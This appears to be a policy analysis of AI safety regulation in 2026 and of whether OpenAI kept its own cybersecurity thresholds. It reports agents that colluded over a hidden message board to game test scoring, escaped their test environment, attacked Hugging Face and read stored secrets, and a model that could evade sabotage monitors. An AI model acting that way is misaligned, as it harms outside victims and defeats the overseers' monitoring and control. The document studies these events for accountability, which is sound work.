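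The FTC has long applied this rule to privacy policies, many of which were voluntary at first. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of misleading users about how it would use the details it collected. GeoCities denied wrongdoing and settled. The same reasoning could apply to a safety policy. If Harrow advertised that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, and then launched one without waiting for the test, the claim could be deceptive even though Harrow didn't have to make it.

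Such a case has two difficulties. Vague claims about taking safety seriously rarely count as deceptive, because nobody can show that they are false. The FTC would also have to argue that the claim mattered to customers, and someone who uses Harrow's model to write invoices may never have heard of its pathogen exam. Testimony from a bank that chose Harrow because of its security promises would be stronger evidence.

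The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, on 14 October. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said that the agency planned to compel executives to testify.

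The FTC is asking for both marketing and safeguard records, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what they did. That is close to a compliance review, except that the companies can't choose the documents. But the agency usually keeps such material confidential during an investigation, so outsiders may see little of it unless the FTC sues or settles.

State officials acted earlier against OpenAI, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In early August, 15 attorneys general wrote to the company, telling it to preserve everything related to the attack. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and other laws, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The demand partly filled the gap LaRoche identified, because deleting evidence after such a letter would be risky. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall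 announced a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, on unfair competition, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance.

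Section 17200 prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. To prove this, the state has to compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct, so the unfair competition claim depends largely on compliance. The nuisance claim is closer to a question about adequacy. A public nuisance is a hazard to the community at large, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove it. OpenAI could in principle lose on that claim even if every statement it made was true.

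The caption doesn't cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still play a role, because section 17200 lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. The older laws have advantages for Bonta, though. They don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and section 17200 carries a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted one violation per misled customer, the penalties for 400 customers could reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single breach.

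Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He calls this stonewalling, but no court has ruled on the allegation. Officials with the power to demand documents may still have trouble getting them. In a lawsuit by the state, a judge can order OpenAI to produce records and its employees to testify under oath. Elon Musk's case against the company showed how much evidence a lawsuit can uncover.

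| Law | When it applies | What officials or auditors can obtain | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incident reports, and possibly more under future rules | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Incident reports, and evidence for a yearly compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
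| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, model access and source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Already in force | Documents and testimony | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| California's unfair competition law | Already in force | Subpoenaed documents, then court-ordered disclosure | $2,500 per violation |

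### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government has no equivalent of SB 53. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House on 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation. OpenAI says it is honouring this accord by admitting outside evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it gives those evaluators no right to documents the company wants to withhold. It may still have some legal force, because a company that falsely told customers it was keeping the pledge could face a deception claim.

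Congress was considering three main proposals in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies with the legal authority that METR lacks. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

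None of the three would override stronger state laws. This matters because SB 53, California's law, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. CSIS describes a White House proposal from March 2026 for a light national framework that would replace state AI laws, and a federal task force has been under orders since December 2025 to challenge such laws in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that copying California's law nationally wouldn't be enough, because the law gives officials no emergency powers if they learn that a catastrophe is imminent.

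### Do these laws reward vague promises?

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework but barely controls how demanding the framework is. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". Suppose Harrow's lawyers are choosing between two drafts. The first commits Harrow to withholding any model that scores above 95 until its filters work. The second commits it only to "consider appropriate measures" for models that raise significant concerns. The first could cost Harrow money at every launch and the second almost never could, so the lawyers will prefer the second, leaving outsiders without a commitment they can check.

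xAI's policies fit this objection. It exceeded its own numerical limit on dishonesty in August 2025, before SB 53 applied, and the framework it brought into force in June 2026 has no such limit. But the timing doesn't prove that the law caused the change, since critics had also argued that the dishonesty test had little to do with catastrophe.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), makes the best case for flexible duties. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, so that officials can check their claims and legislators can write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster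 than detailed rules can. Anthropic promised to test every three months and later abandoned that promise, which shows how a precise rule can go wrong.

The Carnegie team doesn't think SB 53 is enough. It wants California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also says that how well the law works will depend partly on how much detail companies' frameworks contain. The team is well informed but not entirely detached. Since working on the report, one member has joined the office that receives reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

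Their argument depends on the law producing useful evidence, and a vague framework limits what the law can produce. Companies' launch reports summarise the assessments made under their frameworks, so a company that commits to few assessments will have little to summarise. The reports on internal use might be more revealing, but the public can't read them. SB 53 also gives officials much stronger grounds for trusting what companies report than means of verifying it.

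Researchers could test the objection by counting the numerical limits and firm commitments in each version in Zhu's policy archive, before and after January 2026. If companies covered by the framework duty loosened their wording much more than developers below the revenue threshold, the law would be a likely cause.

Another remedy is to stop relying solely on the company's own text. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out proposals from November under which the state would write baseline standards, require independent verification throughout training and deployment, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. Harrow could no longer lower its legal risk by writing a weaker rule than the state's, though the state would have to keep its standards up to date.

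These proposals are not yet law. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four legislators had drafted bills by 1 December and that Newsom planned another executive order to help agencies prepare for them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he wants to put standards, independent verification and full incident reporting into law. Becerra would probably decide whether to call a special session so that the new rules could take effect immediately.

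## Did OpenAI follow its own cybersecurity thresholds in 2026?

California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies. A court could take years to decide whether that is true, but outsiders can already check much of OpenAI's compliance on cybersecurity. In 2026 OpenAI's models reached both levels of hacking ability at which its Preparedness Framework imposes new duties, and its agents attacked another company after the first level was reached and before the second. OpenAI published an account of what it did each time its models reached a new level.

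### What the framework requires

Under the version issued in April 2025, OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must protect such a model from theft and have safeguards against misuse before release. It must also have safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", because a model that hacks well could do damage without a human directing it.

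A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

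The halt therefore ends once OpenAI has specified the standard, which nobody outside the company has to approve. Another, more demanding clause requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development too, but OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient.

### February: a condition announced on launch day

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, announced the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Each earlier model had failed at least one of three hacking tests, but this one passed all three. It completed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could have argued that the model didn't qualify. It applied the rating because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High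 threshold.

The rating led OpenAI to add safeguards against misuse. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the new filters, and OpenAI began asking people who often used the model for riskier security work to prove their identity.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High model used inside the company needed misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for a High model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

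The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, who had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said proxy tests and expert judgement, including the Safety Advisory Group's, had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

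Calvin's reading is the more natural one. In the framework's table, there is no mention of autonomy in the column that lists the required safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the next column, which explains why a High model might be dangerous. But OpenAI's reading has some support. A separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in High models, which would be partly redundant if a High cybersecurity rating were enough to require those safeguards.

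The evidence on autonomy was thin, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for it. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of its multi-stage attack scenarios, which supports OpenAI's view that the model lacked autonomy. But the American testing institute CAISI saw the model still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours, which suggests otherwise. OpenAI assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out, yet assumed it lacked autonomy because it had no evidence of it, even though it was less able to measure autonomy. The assumption about autonomy exempted OpenAI from a requirement it wasn't ready to meet.

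OpenAI had been monitoring its internal agents for five months, but it reviewed their actions only afterward, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. So if the safeguards were due in February, OpenAI didn't have them. The dispute is almost entirely about what the rule meant, and OpenAI published its interpretation the same day it needed to rely on it.

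### July: the attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High and had just released, also took part.

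METR investigated with Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

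The investigators took no payment. METR also states, in text reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where they say so. But the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The study is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not assess whether OpenAI had followed its policy.

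OpenAI's account is more useful for that because it includes the warnings the company missed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds the June alert.

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised another alert. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
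- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after a system failed. The leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its importance.
- **8 July:** With tests running again, agents rebuilt the message board.
- **10–13 July:** Agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** An alert at OpenAI started an investigation, and the company began stopping the test runs.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

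OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal agents and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest. METR's October review of the July monitoring system found that coverage was imperfect even in those areas.

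OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do. That justified switching off refusals, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try, but the test still needed monitoring.

The attack revived the February dispute. This time the autonomy condition appeared to be met even on OpenAI's own terms, because the agents had acted for days without human direction. OpenAI's best remaining defence is that a test isn't a "large-scale internal deployment". The framework's main text doesn't define that phrase, but it says the policy covers significant agents used only inside the company. With about 1,200 agents running, the scale is hard to dispute. OpenAI can fairly argue that testing isn't deployment, but the reason for the safeguards applies to both, because an agent that escapes from a test can do as much damage as one that escapes from a coding job.

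### Had a model already crossed the Critical line?

Several critics, including Calvin, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, thought the attack itself showed that OpenAI had a Critical model and should have halted its development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*). OpenAI did not say whether the models met the Critical standard. It called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

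Johnston conceded that the framework left room for argument, since the flaws the agents used might not have covered "all severity levels". But that phrase applies only to the first way of reaching Critical. On the second, OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target, or that the agents' strategy wasn't new. It could also say that 700 agents working together achieved more than the model could alone. This last argument would be awkward because OpenAI later let Astra direct up to 64 subordinate agents in the tests that helped show it was Critical.

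OpenAI appears never to have rated the research model Critical, since it later called Astra the first model it was designating at that level. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the research model, which would satisfy any duty to halt from then on. But if the model was already Critical in June, OpenAI kept running it for weeks when it should have stopped. OpenAI's internal test results from May and June would show whether anyone had reason to suspect, before the attack, that the model was Critical.

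### August: the pause

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

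OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical threshold. The next day, OpenAI announced this, paused all Astra work that did not meet new security controls, and said it was monitoring every Astra agent. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

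*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) said the framework required the slowdown, and *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) said the steps followed OpenAI's rules. Both accounts are a little generous, because the rule for a Critical model is to halt development, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and Astra work that met the new controls.

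The policy's wording gives OpenAI two reasonable answers. The rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and in early August the company only suspected that Astra had. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, which it might have done on the day it announced the new controls. OpenAI described those controls at length but didn't say when it settled on a standard, so outsiders can't tell how long the halt should have lasted. Anthropic's 30-day deadline has the same weakness.

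OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after announcing its suspicions about Astra. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had not promised to finish the update by then. But the delay meant OpenAI had to decide what a Critical model required while it was already training one.

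### Policy, danger or publicity?

Given the dates, the Critical rule probably did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face attack, which it uncovered on 19 and 20 July. If the pause began that week, it ended around the time the company first suspected that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI may also have stopped the test runs to protect its own systems. It began stopping them on 19 July, a day before it linked them to the Hugging Face breach and two days before it told the public. Its agents had gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. Any company would have wanted to stop that, even without publicity.

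Outside pressure is harder to rule out as a reason for the longer hold on the largest training run. By then, experts had publicly accused OpenAI of exceeding its own limit, and state attorneys general were demanding information, according to CyberScoop. The restart, at least, doesn't look like an attempt to please officials, since it came four days after Alabama's subpoena.

The best evidence that the framework mattered is that OpenAI treated two groups of models differently in the same month. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools. When it began to suspect that Astra was Critical, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The public pressure was the same for both groups, and OpenAI gave the suspected Critical rating as its reason for the difference. The extra monitoring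 was also expensive, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a careful company might treat its strongest model this way without a written policy.

### September: a designation, a release and a withdrawal

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical cybersecurity threshold. As evidence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system in laboratory tests. Experts supervised but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the official version's protections, then another 12 to adapt its attack to the official version.

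The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. OpenAI published these negative results and still designated Astra Critical, though it could have cited them as a reason to keep the model at High.

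The company released Astra two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it had declined to give a release date on the day of the designation. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group recommended the release before the leadership approved it. The full system card appeared on time, on the day of release, but outsiders had no time to examine the details beforehand.

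OpenAI added substantial safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. A new monitor could also stop tasks in progress when it detected unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

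OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes escape detection when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. This weakness in monitoring mainly concerns whether the safeguards are adequate, but it also bears on compliance because the rule requires the safeguards to be sufficient, and OpenAI judged whether they were.

In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. This was one of the most reassuring results in the system card. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to clarify how the test related to Astra's training and to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. OpenAI deserves credit for adding the warning, but customers who read the card on launch day didn't have it.

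Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI had pulled another release, GPT-6.1, and that the model was likely to face delays, which suggests it was postponed rather than cancelled. The withdrawal would be strong evidence that OpenAI followed its framework if a test result under the framework had led to the decision, especially if the model was otherwise ready. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure that week. California served it with a subpoena on 30 September, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed its investigation. Without a dated record of OpenAI's reason, we can't infer much about the policy from the withdrawal.

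### November: the count of incidents

In a complaint of 16 November, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI kept testing even though it had evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models, and that Hugging Face was one of several victims. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint contrasts this figure with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

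If both figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents at most. That would be a serious gap for a company that describes itself as transparent, but it isn't clearly a breach of the framework. OpenAI promises there to publish test results for major deployments, not a list of every incident. The figures come from the company's opponent in a lawsuit. "Lost control" might cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another attack on the scale of the Hugging Face one, and the total means little without the number of tests.

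The complaint and OpenAI disagree about how the company found out. The complaint says OpenAI, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's August report says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and that the company made the connection the next day and then notified Hugging Face. Emails between the two companies should settle this.

OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It wrote in August that the incident "should never have occurred" and that early signals should have triggered a faster response. It also says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. California can use that claim against OpenAI, because it means the company had effective protections and left them off.

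Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed accidents similar to OpenAI's. The OpenAI case is better documented, partly because OpenAI and METR published so much about it.

### Eight pieces of evidence against four explanations

The table compares the main events with the four explanations of a company's conduct: the policy governs decisions (A), the company reads it narrowly when compliance is burdensome (B), it exists mainly for outside audiences (C), or the company is sincere but can't carry it out (D). "Inconsistent" means the event would be surprising if the explanation were true, and "neutral" means it would be little evidence either way.

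| Evidence | A | B | C | D | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High on suspicion | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent | Consistent | It took on work that its test results didn't strictly require |
| February: it announces the autonomy condition at launch | Inconsistent | Consistent | Neutral | Neutral | The condition removed a duty it wasn't ready to meet |
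| May to July: tests continue despite warnings | Inconsistent | Neutral | Consistent | Consistent | What one team saw didn't reach the people who could act on it |
| July: no reasoning monitors on the tests | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Narrow reading, indifference and slow progress could each leave this gap |
| July and August: it pauses training | Consistent | Neutral | Neutral | Consistent | The pause was costly, but the attack would have pushed most companies to act |
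| August: it monitors Astra more strictly than GPT-5.6 Sol | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent | Neutral | The suspected rating changed what staff had to do |
| August and September: it suspects, then declares, that Astra is Critical | Consistent | Inconsistent | Neutral | Consistent | It had an outside result with which to argue for High |
| November: it had allegedly disclosed 27 of over 80 incidents | Neutral | Consistent | Consistent | Neutral | The framework doesn't require disclosure of each one |

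The table leaves out the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 because, without a known reason, it fits all four explanations about equally well. The missing monitors help to reject A but fit B, C and D about equally well.

OpenAI's handling of the autonomy condition is among the strongest evidence about whether its policy governed its decisions. A company governed by its policy would probably have corrected the wording before the launch or waited until it could meet the rule as written. The Critical rating is evidence that OpenAI did follow its policy, but the timing weakens it. OpenAI made the rating official only when it considered its safeguards ready, and by then the duty to halt could no longer delay the release. Its announcement on 7 August was a greater sacrifice, because it slowed Astra on the basis of a suspicion.

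The pause is weaker evidence than its cost suggests, because a company with a policy for show might also pause after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The fictional Harrow AI's delay was six times as likely under A as under C, but nobody was pressing Harrow to pause. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of pausing after such an attack is 90% for a company governed by its policy and 60% for one whose policy is for show. The pause would then be only 1.5 times as likely under A as under C, and should hardly change our minds.

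Three entries are inconsistent with A, two with C, one with B and none with D. This count makes D look stronger than it is, because almost any behaviour is consistent with a disorganised company. But D does make it unlikely that every lapse would help the company, or that failures would continue once it had the means to prevent them.

The missed warnings pass the first of these checks because they did not help OpenAI. They led to investigations, a lawsuit and a costly pause. The people who noticed the escape in May and those who handled the July outage seem not to have combined what they knew, which is a common failure in large organisations.

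The missing monitors are harder to excuse. OpenAI knew in February that its internal monitoring wasn't good enough for a Safeguards Report, and within three weeks of discovering the attack it was monitoring every Astra agent. It evidently could have done more before July. In its defence, it moved staff from other work during the crisis, so the speed of the repair doesn't show what it could have done in an ordinary month. It had also been extending its monitoring since the previous autumn, starting with the activities it thought most dangerous.

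OpenAI published both system cards on launch day, and such punctuality on easy duties counts slightly against D, although critics say its reports that year lacked the loss-of-control assessments it had described. The monitoring gaps favour D over C fairly clearly, because a company whose policy was only for show would have had little reason to build such a large internal system. They favour D over B only a little, mostly because of the missed warnings.

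### A judgement, and what would overturn it

OpenAI probably complied with its Critical rule for Astra (about 75% likely). It acted on a suspicion before it had to, strengthened its safeguards, and obtained the approvals its framework requires. The main doubt is whether it kept training Astra before it had specified a Critical standard. Safety Advisory Group minutes from early August could reverse this judgement if they show that the group already considered Astra Critical and had no standard to apply, as could earlier test results that met the Critical definition but that nobody acted on.

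OpenAI probably (about 65%) broke its High rule on misalignment safeguards before the July attack. The models were capable enough, the agents ran on a large scale, and the rule appears to have applied even on OpenAI's narrower reading. A Safeguards Report from before July that covered these tests, or an earlier document limiting the duty to everyday use inside the company, would overturn this conclusion. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the best evidence would be drafts of the framework from early 2025. OpenAI was clarifying its rule in February if those drafts contain the autonomy condition, and changing it if the condition first appears in early 2026.

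D is the most likely explanation of OpenAI's conduct up to July, at about 45%, followed by B at 40%, C at 10% and A at 5%. These are rough judgements, and there is low confidence that D is more likely than B. A message in which a manager refused to monitor the tests because of cost or delay would make B much more likely than D. Records showing that a team was already extending the monitors to those tests, and had asked for the computing power to do it, would strengthen D.

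OpenAI's conduct since July fits A much better than B, but the company has been under scrutiny the whole time. The next evidence will be the framework it is rewriting. If the new version expressly requires monitoring during tests and keeps the duty to halt, OpenAI will have accepted rules that would have restricted it in 2026. If the new version excludes tests from "deployment", or requires OpenAI only to slow down instead of halting, B will look considerably more likely.

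Much of the evidence should already exist, because OpenAI promises in the framework to document the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasons. California can ask for those records in its lawsuit, and if there are none for July, OpenAI would need to explain why.
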